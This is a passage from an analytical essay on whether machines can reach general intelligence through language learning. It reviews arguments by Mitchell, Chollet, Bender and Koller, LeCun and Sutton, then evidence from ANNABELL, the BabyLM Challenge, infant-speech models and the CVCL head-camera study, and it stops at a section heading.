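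Like Dreyfus, she calls the missing ingredient common sense. She means the basic knowledge that infants have, perhaps from birth, about space, time, causes, objects and other agents, together with the ability to form general concepts and draw analogies. She is open to machines that learn as children do, and recommends studying how young children develop these abilities. She notes that Turing suggested something similar.

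The best reply to Mitchell is that GPT-3 was already much more general than a chess program. Deep Blue could only play chess, while GPT-3 could attempt a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability known as few-shot learning. It had learned something useful about addition but hadn't mastered it. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that, given such examples, GPT-3 got essentially all two-digit additions right, but only about 80% of three-digit ones and a quarter of four-digit ones.

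*Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a 2021 forum post, uses rough numbers to compare the breadth of a chess program with that of GPT-3. If chess covers 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 covers 1%, then GPT-3 is a thousand times broader and would need to be only a hundred times broader still to reach general intelligence. The reviewer agrees that the first-step fallacy is real but objects to treating the two systems as similar. The reviewer adds that even the methods behind game programs could be extended, since DeepMind moved quickly from AlphaGo, which played only Go, to MuZero, which also learned Atari video games.

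This is a fair point about breadth, which Mitchell's short list of examples doesn't address. But the percentages prove less than they seem to, because they treat general intelligence as a single quantity, an assumption Mitchell rejects. If the missing 99% includes an ability that no amount of text can teach, a factor of a hundred doesn't measure how far systems are from acquiring it.

### Skill and intelligence

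François Chollet gives a more exact reason for distrusting impressive results. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he separates skill, or how well a system does a task, from intelligence, or how efficiently it acquires new skills. With several weighting terms left out, his measure looks like this:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [ difficulty of generalisation / (prior knowledge + experience) ]

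Prior knowledge is whatever helpful information the system starts with, including anything its developers built in. Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. The difficulty of generalisation increases with how much the test differs from what the training covered.

A score alone does not show whether a solver can generalise. Suppose a puzzle has a grid of nine squares, each black or white, and the solver has to draw its mirror image. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible grids. A person who sees three examples will probably get all the others right. A program that only stores answers can score 90% if its training covers 461 of the grids, and 100% if it covers them all. If the grid grows to sixteen squares, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible grids, and the program needs a new set of stored answers, while the person needs no more examples. A program with the mirror rule written into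 it would score 100% without any examples, but the programmer would have done the generalising.

Language models do more than store answers, as their success with new sentences shows. But a high score after vast training could come from a system that generalises well or from one that has seen nearly everything. Telling the two apart requires knowing what was in the training data, and for the largest models, few people outside the companies that built them know this. Chollet's solution was ARC, a test of small coloured-grid puzzles that each have a new rule and only a few examples. AI systems did badly on it for years but have since improved greatly.

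Efficient learning matters when a task keeps changing. Tax law changes, so a system that needs a million examples of every new rule will always be out of date. If the rules stayed the same, a client who wants a correct tax return would have no reason to care how many examples the system needed. A more serious difficulty is deciding how much prior preparation to count. GPT-3 could pick up a simple task from a few examples, but only after training on hundreds of billions of tokens. Evolution also prepared people to learn, and nobody knows how to compare the two.

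### The octopus and the meaning of words

According to Nirenburg (1995), Bar-Hillel believed that a machine would have to process meaning to translate really well. Machines now translate well, so either they process meaning to some degree or he was wrong about what translation requires. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a machine trained only on text does not learn meaning, however fluent it becomes.

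*Climbing towards NLU* (2020) defines form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Text contains only form, so a network that learns only to predict text has nothing to learn this relation from, just as nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone.

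Their octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable that two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, use to exchange messages. It is extremely good at finding patterns but has never seen the islands or anything on them. In time it can predict one islander's replies well enough to cut the cable and answer in that islander's place. Small talk goes smoothly. Then the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how it went, and the octopus can only offer vague praise because it has no idea what a coconut or a rope is. Later, a bear attacks the islander, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it has no similar exchange to draw on.

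Bender and Koller also describe a learner that reads an enormous amount of code in the programming language Java but never sees a program run. They argue that it could not work out what a given program outputs.

These stories have not held up well as predictions about what text-trained systems can do. Language models give sensible advice about bears and can often predict the output of a short program. But they have had much more to learn from than the octopus, including survival guides and much published code with comments and tests that state the correct output. A defender of the argument can say that the model is only passing on what people who have dealt with bears know, though the same is true of most people who give advice about bears.

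In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill question the definition of meaning. They argue that much of what a word means lies in how its concept relates to other concepts. For example, nobody learns what "unless" or "mortgage" means just by looking at an object. A model can learn many such relations from text, because people's use of words reflects them.

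Text may even narrow down which words go with which things. Suppose a network reads only sentences such as "the cup is left of the plate". If someone swapped "left" and "right" throughout, the text would still describe a possible table, so the network can't tell which direction is which. But if someone swapped "hot" and "cold" in a broader text, it would describe people boiling water until it was cold, which doesn't happen. The more a body of text covers, the fewer ways there are to match its words to the world. Some ambiguity may remain however much text the network reads, but a few labelled pictures could remove it.

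Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems that learn from form alone, so it doesn't cover one that also learns from pictures or actions. The argument also has less force if general intelligence is defined only by what a system can do. A machine that did everything an understanding speaker can do would meet that definition even if it grasped no meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. Their octopus thought experiment is a good reason to expect particular gaps in what a text-trained machine can do, which people can test for, but a much weaker reason to think that such a machine can't be widely capable.

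### What LeCun and Sutton would build instead

Like Turing, some of the best-known critics of language models want machines to learn nearly everything for themselves, but they think language is the wrong place to start. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, emphasises what text leaves out. Mitchell quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that computers match adults at intelligence tests more easily than they match one-year-olds at perception and movement. LeCun concludes that researchers should work on the abilities that one-year-olds have.

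He often compares the data a child takes in through sight with the text used to train a language model. In a 2024 version, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry some 20 megabytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly fifty times as much as the training text of a large language model at the time. The comparison shows how much experience text leaves out, but bytes are a poor measure of what a learner gains, because most of what the eye receives repeats what it received a moment before. Children who are blind from birth get none of this data and still learn to speak and reason.

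LeCun has also argued that a model which writes one token at a time is bound to go wrong in long answers. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of error on each token, the chance that it writes 500 tokens without an error is less than 1%. The calculation is correct, but it holds only if errors are independent and the model never recovers from one. Many models now write out long chains of reasoning and go back when they find mistakes, and they often do better with more tokens.

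In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed training a network mainly on video. Given part of a scene, the network would predict a compressed description of the rest instead of a full picture, so it would not have to predict details such as how every leaf will move. To act, the machine would use this network to predict the results of several possible actions, then choose the action whose predicted result came closest to its goal. LeCun wants to use as little reinforcement learning as possible.

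A machine may not be able to learn about causes just by watching. A comment under the *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* suggests this is why an intelligent machine needs a body. A robot that handles blocks can compare what happens when it pushes one with what happens when it doesn't, whereas thousands of hours of video may never contain that comparison.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, considers this kind of experience central. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models learn to predict what a person would say, when they should be learning to predict what will happen. He also objected that predicting text is not a real goal, because it doesn't aim to change anything in the world. In his view, a system without a goal can't tell good actions from bad ones, so it can't learn from its own experience while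 in use.

Sutton would build an agent that acts, receives rewards and keeps learning throughout its life. Turing's objection that rewards carry little information applies to this plan too. Sutton's best-known method, temporal-difference learning, deals with part of the problem. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the total reward to expect from each situation s. After every step it computes

δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

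where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ, which is at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose a chess program puts its chance of winning at 0.7, and at 0.4 after its opponent's reply. With γ at 1 and no reward yet, δ is −0.3, so the program lowers its estimate for the earlier position without waiting for the game to end. The final result still has to come from outside, but it no longer has to correct every move by itself.

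*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Supporters of larger networks often cite this essay, as does the reviewer of Mitchell's paper. But Sutton thinks that language models depend heavily on human knowledge, since people wrote the text they learn from, and that systems that learn from experience will overtake them once the text runs out.

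He may be right about the long run, but developers currently get good results by pre-training on text and then using reinforcement learning. Systems that learn only by acting, such as AlphaZero, have so far been much narrower. Anyone who predicts that learning by acting, or LeCun's training on video, will lead to a general mind also has to assume that no new kind of obstacle lies ahead.

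## Small systems that learn from words alone

Large language models are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so their abilities show little about what a system can learn from the amount of language an ordinary person encounters. Some researchers have trained systems on much less. ANNABELL, a neural network from 2015, learned from about nine hundred typed sentences. In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, teams train language models on about as many words as a child might hear by the age of twelve. If learning a language also develops broader abilities, a small system that learns grammar well should pick up some everyday knowledge and some ability to reason.

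### How a teacher trained ANNABELL

*A Cognitive Neural Architecture Able to Learn and Communicate through Natural Language* (Golosio, Cangelosi and colleagues, 2015) describes ANNABELL, a system of 2.1 million artificial neurons built to model how the brain handles language rather than to serve as a useful chatbot. The researchers say it starts with no knowledge of what words mean, what classes they belong to or how phrases fit together. Its design follows a psychological theory of working memory, the small store in which people hold whatever they are thinking about.

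ANNABELL's short-term memory holds the current phrase, up to four words the system is focusing on, and a list of goals. It can also detect when the same word appears in two of these places. A long-term memory stores the phrases that the teacher types and links each one to the groups of words in it. A part called the central executive chooses the next operation from a simple set, such as skipping a word, copying a few words, looking up a stored phrase that contains them, or giving them as the answer. The researchers built in these operations, but ANNABELL has to learn when to use each one.

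Suppose the teacher has typed "the dog is a mammal", along with similar sentences about other animals, and now types "tell me a mammal". The lesson goes roughly like this:

1. The teacher tells the program which answer to look for, in this case "dog".
2. ANNABELL tries partly random sequences of operations. Eventually one sequence copies "mammal", uses it to look up "the dog is a mammal", copies "dog" and gives that as the answer.
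3. The teacher approves, and the program recalls the whole sequence.
4. For each step, the program strengthens the connections between the state of short-term memory at that moment and the operation that followed.

When ANNABELL is later asked a similar question, its central executive picks the operations most strongly connected to the current state. After one lesson about one mammal, ANNABELL could answer the same question about reptiles, birds and every other category it had read about, because the reward changed the choice of operations rather than attaching a particular answer to a particular question. This is a small example of the quick learning that Mikolov and colleagues hoped for.

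The teacher could also type rules in plain English. One rule was to compare ANNABELL's age with another person's when asked whether that person was older or younger. ANNABELL had already learned to count, and had read that it was four and that its friend Letizia was five. When the teacher asked "is your friend younger than you?", it answered "no, she is older". But the teacher had already led it step by step through similar questions, so it didn't learn to answer from the typed rule alone. The teacher also supplied target answers, which gave ANNABELL much more information than approval alone, and Turing had noticed that rewards convey little information.

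ANNABELL started with no knowledge of language, but it received whole words, so it never had to find them in a stream of sounds or letters. Its built-in operations for copying and looking up phrases also suit question answering very well. Its success is therefore fair evidence that a machine can learn to use simple sentences without a built-in grammar or dictionary. It is much weaker evidence of what a general-purpose learner could do with so few examples.

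### The comparison with a four-year-old

Press accounts usually reported that ANNABELL received 1,587 sentences and produced 521, using 312 different words. The World Economic Forum's *What happens when an AI system learns to talk?*, originally a Quartz article, credited ANNABELL with "the fluency of a four-year-old child".

ANNABELL learned from only 887 of the 1,587 sentences, made up of 745 statements and 142 training questions. The other 700 were test questions. At the average of 5.6 words per sentence, ANNABELL learned from about 5,000 words, which is less than a child hears in a day. A child hears between two and seven million words a year, or roughly 5,500 to 19,000 a day.

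The system did well on questions like the ones in its lessons. Golosio and colleagues trained and tested it four times, with different training questions each time. On average, it correctly answered 82.4% of the test questions about people, 85.3% of those about parts of the body, and 95.3% of those about categories of animals. It also learned to fetch objects in a simulated house by typing directions. It succeeded in 83% of trials after one example and in all of them after five.

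The paper's phrase "at the level of about 4-years old child" describes the sentences, which Golosio and colleagues wrote using research on early language assessment. They wrote many of them as if for a four-year-old girl with a sister, grandparents and a friend. They tested no four-year-olds, and the only child whose speech they compared with ANNABELL's was a boy called David, who was five years and ten months old when researchers recorded him talking to his mother. ANNABELL held a similar conversation after practising one with the same kind of sentences but different events. David used 134 words, 86 of them different, and ANNABELL used 111, 75 of them different. The two conversations therefore had a similar variety of words, but these counts don't measure whether ANNABELL understood as much as David or could have talked about anything else.

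Better evidence came from replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the tests with random strings of letters. ANNABELL still answered about 88% of the questions about people and the body, and 77% of those about categories, so it had learned patterns that did not depend on particular words. But ANNABELL treats every word as equally different from every other, so to it a nonsense word is no more unusual than a real one. This also keeps it from learning that "dog" is closer in meaning to "cat" than to "Tuesday".

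It did less well with sentence structures that were not in its training. In a test with 462 structures, it had to work out who did what to whom. It got 9.2% of these roles wrong and made at least one mistake in 36.7% of the sentences. An earlier model designed for this task made mistakes in 24.4% of sentences.

Bruno Golosio told Quartz that ANNABELL was a step toward supporting the idea that language and reasoning don't require innate knowledge, but that it lacked intuition, creativity and curiosity. Some of his colleagues later extended it. *Learning Actions From Natural Language Instructions Using an ON-World Embodied Cognitive Architecture* (Giorgi, Cangelosi and Masala, 2021) describes using the design in a humanoid robot that connected words with objects and movements, and mentions earlier work in which it learned more than one language. The robot could do things that ANNABELL could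 not, but only after the researchers had added new ways of storing and retrieving knowledge. ANNABELL was useful to build on, but its skill with language did not grow into these other skills by itself.

### A child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge uses ordinary neural networks and far more text. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report on its first year, 2023, in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. Children hear two to seven million words a year, including speech they overhear, so a twelve-year-old has heard 24 to 84 million. The organisers rounded this up to 100 million words for their larger limit on training text. Their smaller limit, 10 million, corresponds to the first two to five years of life.

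BERT, a small model by current standards, was trained on more than three billion words. Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *BabyBabelLM* that recent large models are trained on over 10 trillion words, more than 100,000 times the higher BabyLM limit.

More than half of the text that the organisers supplied in 2023 came from speech or scripted dialogue, including many film subtitles. The rest included children's books and Wikipedia. Only about 5% was speech addressed to children, and the organisers raised this to 29% in 2024. From then on, teams could also choose their own text within the word limit.

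The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, scored 85% after training on 100 million words and 80% after training on 10 million. Llama 2, which Meta trained on about two trillion tokens, scored 84%.

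ELC-BERT learned by filling in hidden words, using the words on both sides. In most networks of this kind, each layer in a stack works on what the layer below it produced. Each layer of ELC-BERT instead receives a weighted mixture of the results from all the layers below. ELC-BERT scored 0.74 overall, compared with 0.71 for Llama 2.

That lead came from one unusual test, which measures what kind of rule a model tends to learn. For example, a model might learn to sort sentences from examples in which every "yes" sentence contains both an adjective and the word "the", while every "no" sentence contains neither. How it then classifies "A big dog barked" shows whether it learned the grammatical rule about adjectives or the superficial one about "the". On a scale from −1 (always the superficial rule) to 1 (always the grammatical one), ELC-BERT scored 0.47 and Llama 2 scored 0.26. The test counted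 for a fifth of the total, so it gave ELC-BERT an advantage of 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.042, more than its whole lead. Llama 2 did better on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, even though it had only examples in its prompt while the small models had extra training for each task.

ELC-BERT's training also went through the 100 million words more than 450 times, which adds up to 45 billion words. No child hears every sentence 450 times, but the organisers at first defended repetition by arguing that people revisit their experiences in memory. They later decided that hundreds of repetitions were unrealistic, and since 2025 they have limited competition entries to about ten passes.

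*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes the next winner, GPT-BERT. It learned both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next word, and its designers found that about one part prediction to seven parts filling in worked well. With 100 million words, it scored 86.1% on BLiMP, within 2.5 percentage points of people. The organisers found that entries that used more computing power tended to score higher, although the word limits were the same for everyone. This suggests that networks can still learn more grammar from a fixed amount of text, though doing so takes a lot of computation.

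*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the 2025 winners kept GPT-BERT's design but hid easily predicted words less often, so that training concentrated on the hard ones. The 2026 competition adds Dutch and Chinese, and its workshop takes place in late October.

In 2023, 13 of the 31 BabyLM teams also tried teaching in stages, arranging their text or training by difficulty, for example with short sentences or common words first. Most found no consistent benefit, and the approach did not do well on average in 2024 either. This is some evidence that a machine doesn't need the kind of syllabus Mikolov and colleagues planned. But the BabyLM teams mostly just rearranged text, whereas each task in the syllabus was supposed to build on skills the machine had already mastered.

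### Did models that learned grammar also learn facts?

Researchers often distinguish formal competence, which is knowing the rules of a language, from functional competence, which is using language to understand the world, reason and act. The 2024 challenge allows a direct comparison of the two because the organisers added a test called Elements of World Knowledge, or EWoK, which covers topics such as physical properties, social situations and where objects are. In one item, for example, a piano might be in front of Ali, who then turns left. The model should assign a higher probability to the piano now being on Ali's right than on Ali's left. Like BLiMP, EWoK compares the probabilities of similar pieces of text, and guessing scores 50%.

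The results below are percentages from Mueller and colleagues. The organisers trained LTG-BERT for comparison, and the other models are competition entries.

| Model | Word limit | Grammar (BLiMP) | World knowledge (EWoK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86.1 | 58.4 |
| BabbleGPT | 100 million | 77.9 | 52.0 |
| LTG-BERT | 100 million | 69.2 | 51.9 |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81.2 | 54.6 |
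| DeBaby | 10 million | 74.2 | 54.3 |

GPT-BERT had the competition's highest score on EWoK, a test of world knowledge, at 58.4%. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-BERT scored 72 on grammar and 17 on world knowledge. BabbleGPT scored almost nine points higher than LTG-BERT on grammar but about the same on world knowledge. DeBaby scored slightly higher than BabbleGPT on world knowledge, despite scoring lower on grammar and being allowed only a tenth as many training words. So the models mostly learned grammar without learning facts about the world, and getting better at grammar did not reliably improve their world knowledge.

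Several teams originally reported EWoK scores of 60% to 70% because the scoring software had a flaw: it always chose the same option when a model gave both options the same probability. Most scores fell to between 50% and 60% once the organisers made the software break ties at random.

Mueller and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The training text may not contain the knowledge that EWoK tests, or current networks may learn grammar more easily than how things in the world relate to each other. The choice of text probably isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-BERT's training text gave it many opportunities to learn basic facts. Bazin and colleagues report that one third of the text came from BabyLM, one third from educational web pages, and one third from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-like material written by a larger language model.

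Another reason to expect the gap is that a network trained to predict text learns from examples, and a small text has far more examples of a common grammatical rule than of a rarely mentioned fact. Suppose a text of 100 million words contains 10 million sentences, and half of them show that verbs agree with their subjects. The network then gets five million examples of the rule. If the text mentions once in every million words that glass breaks when it falls, the network gets only 100 examples of that fact, and repeated passes through the text add no new ones. At the same rate, 10 trillion words would contain 10 million examples, so a shortage of data could easily produce models that know grammar and little else.

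The evidence on reasoning is less clear. GPT-BERT scored 81.5% on GLUE, which includes reading comprehension and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but it had extra training on each of these tasks. Without that training, the organisers' own comparison models often did no better than chance. The GLUE scores show that a small language model can learn such tasks from many labelled examples, as BERT did in the experiments by Yogatama and colleagues, but not that GPT-BERT had learned to reason by reading.

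Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, say that it is still hard to get models of this size to learn a task from examples in a prompt. A BabyLM model can tell good English from bad, but it generally can't yet use English to learn something new. This matters a great deal to the argument that people could teach a machine almost anything through language.

### Learning from conversation

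Children mostly learn language by talking with other people, but very little of the BabyLM text resembles those conversations. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a small model only on transcribed conversations between children and their caregivers. They divided 10 million words of these transcripts into three-turn exchanges and trained the model on the full set ten times.

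The model did worse than a standard comparison model on most of the tests. It scored 56% on BLiMP, compared with 72%, and 50% on EWoK, which is no better than guessing. It outperformed the comparison model on a test that Padovani and colleagues designed themselves. For each caregiver utterance, the model had to give the child's real reply a higher probability than a random reply of the same length. It was right 64.3% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the comparison model.

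The researchers then tried to improve it with feedback. First they showed it real and random replies together and adjusted its weights to favour the real ones. This raised its score on choosing replies to 68.4%, but its grammar did not improve. They also tried reinforcement learning with four kinds of reward, all dependent on other language models. In one version, a larger model rated each reply from 0 to 5. With every kind of reward, the score on choosing replies fell slightly, to between 60.6% and 63.7%. ANNABELL had learned quickly from approval, probably because it only had to choose among a few ready-made operations, whereas here reinforcement learning had to adjust a network with 135 million weights.

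Other results with children's conversations are mixed. Padovani and colleagues cite a model trained on five million words of speech addressed to children that matched a model trained on 30 billion words on a grammar test with a simple vocabulary. They also cite models that failed to learn how English forms questions. To turn "the boy who is hungry is crying" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. Moving the first one instead gives "is the boy who hungry is crying?", and the models tended toward simple word-order rules like this.

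Bazin and colleagues conclude that models trained on realistic amounts and kinds of text generally don't match people on grammar tests, and that making the text more childlike has mixed effects. They take this as a sign that the models and children learn differently in important ways. They also question the tests, because a sentence's probability depends on its meaning as well as its grammar, and because people can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative.

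These are serious problems for anyone who wants to use BabyLM models to explain how children learn. They matter less to whether a machine can learn most of English grammar from a modest amount of text, and there GPT-BERT's result is still impressive. Its use of Cosmopedia makes that result harder to interpret, because the 100-million-word limit counts only the text in Cosmopedia, and the model that wrote that text was trained on far more.

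### What a failure can show

The low EWoK scores are good evidence that learning the rules of a language doesn't automatically bring knowledge of the world. They are much weaker evidence that a machine can't learn about the world from text, because small models would score close to 50% whether text could never teach such things or it could but the models had read too little.

The network's size could also be responsible, because a small network may have little capacity left for rarely mentioned facts once it has learned grammar. Some teams in 2023 got better results with larger models, but others did well with very small ones, so that year's entries don't settle the question.

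A child who has heard 100 million words has also spent twelve years dropping things, getting lost and watching people. The BabyLM limits match only the number of words. A twelve-year-old's knowledge therefore doesn't show that 100 million words are enough to teach it, so a model's failure to learn the same things from that many words isn't evidence that something is wrong with learning from words.

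Researchers could separate these explanations by training the same design, in several network sizes, on increasing amounts of similar text and testing whether its knowledge of the world improves. GPT-BERT's EWoK score rose from 54.6% to 58.4% when its training text grew from 10 million to 100 million words. The gain is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if the models had too little training text, and models trained on trillions of words do get many everyday facts right.

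## Systems that learn from a child's sights and sounds, or by acting

The BabyLM models read text, but a child also hears voices, sees what people are talking about, and acts. Four recent studies gave machines some of this experience. One trained models on speech from eight children's homes, two used video from cameras young children wore on their heads, and the fourth had a simulated robot learn commands by trying to carry them out. Grounding is researchers' term for the connection between words and the things, sights and actions they refer to. If machines need grounding before language can lead to wider abilities, the systems that see or act should have an advantage over those that only read or listen.

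### Finding words in a stream of speech

The First 1,000 Days project, based at Princeton University, recorded 15 American families for 12 to 14 hours a day during the first thousand days of a baby's life. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each child on the recordings from eight of the homes. A program picked out the speech near the child, which came to between 1,900 and 6,600 hours per home, or roughly 6 to 27 million words. The journal *Science* has since published the study, according to Кузнецова–Фантони's (2026) report for the Russian science site N + 1, *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*.

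All eight models have the same design and start with random weights. The first part, the encoder, cuts speech into slices of 20 milliseconds and gives each slice one of 512 labels. The labels have no preset meanings. During training, one copy of the encoder receives a full passage and labels it, while another receives the passage with 80% of it hidden and predicts the first copy's labels for the hidden parts. The encoder gets better at this by learning regularities in speech, such as which sounds tend to follow which.

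The second part, the predictor, works like a language model, except that its tokens are the encoder's labels. The third part is a dictionary, a growing list of the words whose sounds the predictor has learned to predict.

A simulated day goes like this:

1. The model hears a day's worth of speech in the order in which the family spoke it. This is two hours a day at first and rises to eight hours by the age of 14 months.
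2. At the end of the day it hears speech from earlier days again, with recent days more likely to come up. Counting the first hearing, it goes through a day's worth of speech 25 to 40 times.
3. The predictor's weights barely change in the early months, and change more once the encoder's labels have settled down.

At the end of each week, the researchers tested the model on the next week's speech and added any newly learned words to the dictionary.

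They looked most closely at a child they called Coral. By a simulated age of about 15 months, the labels in Coral's model matched 38 of the 39 English phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words such as "bat" and "pat". The missing one was the consonant in the middle of "measure", which rarely came up. The eight models learned 37.5 phonemes on average. The standard was fairly lenient, since a phoneme counted as learned once 30% of its occurrences got labels that belonged mainly to it. By 24 months, Coral's model had also learned thousands of words, including nearly all of the 649 on a standard checklist of children's vocabulary.

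Unlike the BabyLM models, it had to discover its own units, as Mikolov and colleagues wanted their Learner to do.

### What the model heard, and what counted as a word

The models did not learn from the families' actual voices, though. The home recordings were full of echoes and background noise, so the researchers had one program transcribe them and another read the transcripts aloud. They used eight adult female voices for each home, with the mother's voice, or a close imitation of it, for 30% of the passages. Even the words of fathers and brothers were therefore in a woman's voice. The new audio lacked the original rhythm and melody of the speech, and the models did not have to distinguish speech from background noise such as a running tap.

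Raviv and colleagues list this as a limitation, and started training at two months of age to leave room for a future model that first learns to separate speech from noise. The model also got some outside help from the clean voices. The program that read the transcripts aloud had learned from many recordings of other people, so its pronunciation was probably far more regular than a parent's.

A larger limitation is that the models learned word forms without meanings. The study counts "banana" as learned if a model predicts the right sounds with high confidence through at least 90% of the word's length, on 15 occasions. The model has never seen a banana and has no way to pick one out. For the children's scores, parents reported each month which words their child understood. A child who understands "banana" might look round for one or reach for it. The study therefore compares a model's ability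 to predict the sounds of words with a child's understanding of them.

The researchers also used the transcripts in the test, starting a new stretch of sound for scoring where each word began. A good score therefore shows that the model could predict how a word continued, but it is weaker evidence that the model could have found the start of the word by itself.

### How the models kept pace with the children

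The models seemed to learn words on almost the same timetable as the children. The researchers compared the ages at which each child and its model reached 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the checklist, and found an average difference of 22 days. This is less surprising than it sounds, because they had used each child's own progress to set the pace of its model. One setting was how many times the model adjusted its weights for each hour of speech:

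updates per hour ≈ 100,000 / (H · X)

Here H is the number of hours of speech the child had heard by the age at which it understood 50 words, and X is the number of times the model goes through each day's speech. If X is 25, the model of a child who understood 50 words after 1,000 hours gets 4 updates per hour, and the model of a child who took 2,000 hours gets 2. The second model learns more slowly because the researchers gave it fewer updates per hour.

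They also timed the predictor's main period of learning by the age at which the child knew half the checklist. That age was also one of those they used to compare the two, so the agreement there mostly comes from the fitting. They fitted the steepness of the learning curves less directly, and it matched only partly. The models tended to start learning words a little later than the children and then learn them faster.

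Some of the comparison also relies on estimates. The parents reported which words their children understood only until the children were 16 months old, and the researchers extrapolated the children's curves from there. Three of the homes had too little usable speech for a full run, so the researchers extrapolated the model's curve for those homes too.

The experiments that changed the amount of speech are more informative, because nobody adjusted the models to produce a particular answer. With 10% of Coral's daily speech, a little under an hour, the model learned none of the checklist words by 24 months. With 30%, or about 2.6 hours a day, it learned 80 of the 649. With 70%, it learned about nine tenths as many as with the full amount. Less common words needed still more speech. With half the daily speech, the model's total vocabulary was only about 19% of what it was with the full amount.

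Raviv and colleagues take this as a sign of how much children depend on a rich flow of talk. It may also mean that the model learns much less efficiently than a child. At the rates of talk in these homes, 2.6 hours comes to between 7,000 and 10,000 words a day. The BabyLM organisers estimate that some children hear only about 5,500 words a day, and those children still learn to speak. On a full day, Coral's model received speech at a rate of about 10 million words a year, more than the organisers' highest estimate for a child, which is seven million.

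The model then went through the equivalent of each day's speech at least 25 times. With only one to five passes, it had trouble learning words at all. Кузнецова–Фантони reports that in the published version, too, models without the nightly review struggled even when they were given plenty of speech. Raviv and colleagues compare the review to sleep, during which the brain reactivates recent experiences. There is good evidence for this reactivation in animals, and some evidence that sleep helps infants generalise the meanings of new words. But this doesn't show that a baby's brain goes over the equivalent of a whole day's speech two dozen times. The BabyLM organisers now allow only about ten passes.

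The study is still good evidence that a network with no built-in knowledge of language can learn the phonemes of English, and the forms of many words, from what people say around a child. This weakens the case for inborn knowledge of these particular parts of language. But it provides little evidence about whether such a learner would develop broader abilities. That question is easier to study with speech-only models trained on far more recordings.

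### Matching words to what one child saw

A network that only hears the word "ball" can't learn which thing in the room it names. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024) describes an attempt to teach a network this from video of one child's life, by Vong, Wang and colleagues, including Brenden Lake, who had earlier tested networks on the SCAN commands. Sam, a boy in Australia, wore a helmet camera on and off from the age of six months until just after his second birthday, according to MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI* (2024). The researchers used 61 hours of video, about 1% of the time he was awake, and paired 600,000 frames with 37,500 utterances by people around him.

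Their model, CVCL, has one network that turns a frame into a list of numbers and another that turns an utterance into a list of the same length. The utterances reach it as written words, so unlike the Princeton models it doesn't have to find words in sound. For every frame i and utterance j in a batch, the program computes a similarity s(i, j) between the two lists. It then works out the probability that frame i belongs with its own utterance:

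p = e^s(i, i) / Σⱼ e^s(i, j)

Training adjusts the weights to raise this probability. Suppose a frame shows a ball, and the batch contains the utterance "roll the ball" and two others. If all three similarities start at 0, the right utterance gets a probability of one third. If training raises its similarity to 2 and leaves the others at 0, the probability becomes 7.4 / (7.4 + 1 + 1), or about 0.79. The word "ball" accompanies pictures of balls more often than pictures of cribs or cats, so over many batches the numbers for the word move close to the numbers for pictures of balls.

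The method has to work despite many mismatches between what the child sees and what he hears. In one frame, Sam is looking at a shape sorter while a parent tells him that he likes the string.

To test CVCL, the researchers gave it a word and four pictures, and it chose the picture whose numbers were most similar to the word's. It was right 62% of the time with frames from Sam's footage, compared with 25% for guessing, but only 35% of the time with new pictures of objects on plain backgrounds. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100, these results come to 49 and 13. The model had learned something about the names of Sam's toys and furniture, but much less of what it learned applied to other people's.

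Lake told MIT Technology Review that the task is difficult because any word has infinitely many possible meanings. A toddler who hears "ball" in a messy living room might take it to mean the sofa, the colour red or the time of day. CVCL shows that simple pairing can rule out many of these meanings. But a choice between four pictures of different objects doesn't test the harder cases, because a network that had learned "ball" as "round" or "toy on the floor" would often choose the right picture anyway.

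Scientific American quotes Lake as saying that current models get more input than they need to make meaningful generalisations. The score on Sam's own footage supports this for common objects in one home, but the score on new pictures is only weak support. CVCL is more useful as a reply to Bender and Koller's argument about an octopus that had never seen a coconut. CVCL began to connect words with things after a modest amount of footage of ordinary family life, without prepared labels. Learning the link between words and things, which text can't supply, may therefore not need much extra data, at least for things that people name while looking at them.

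### When people talk about something out of view

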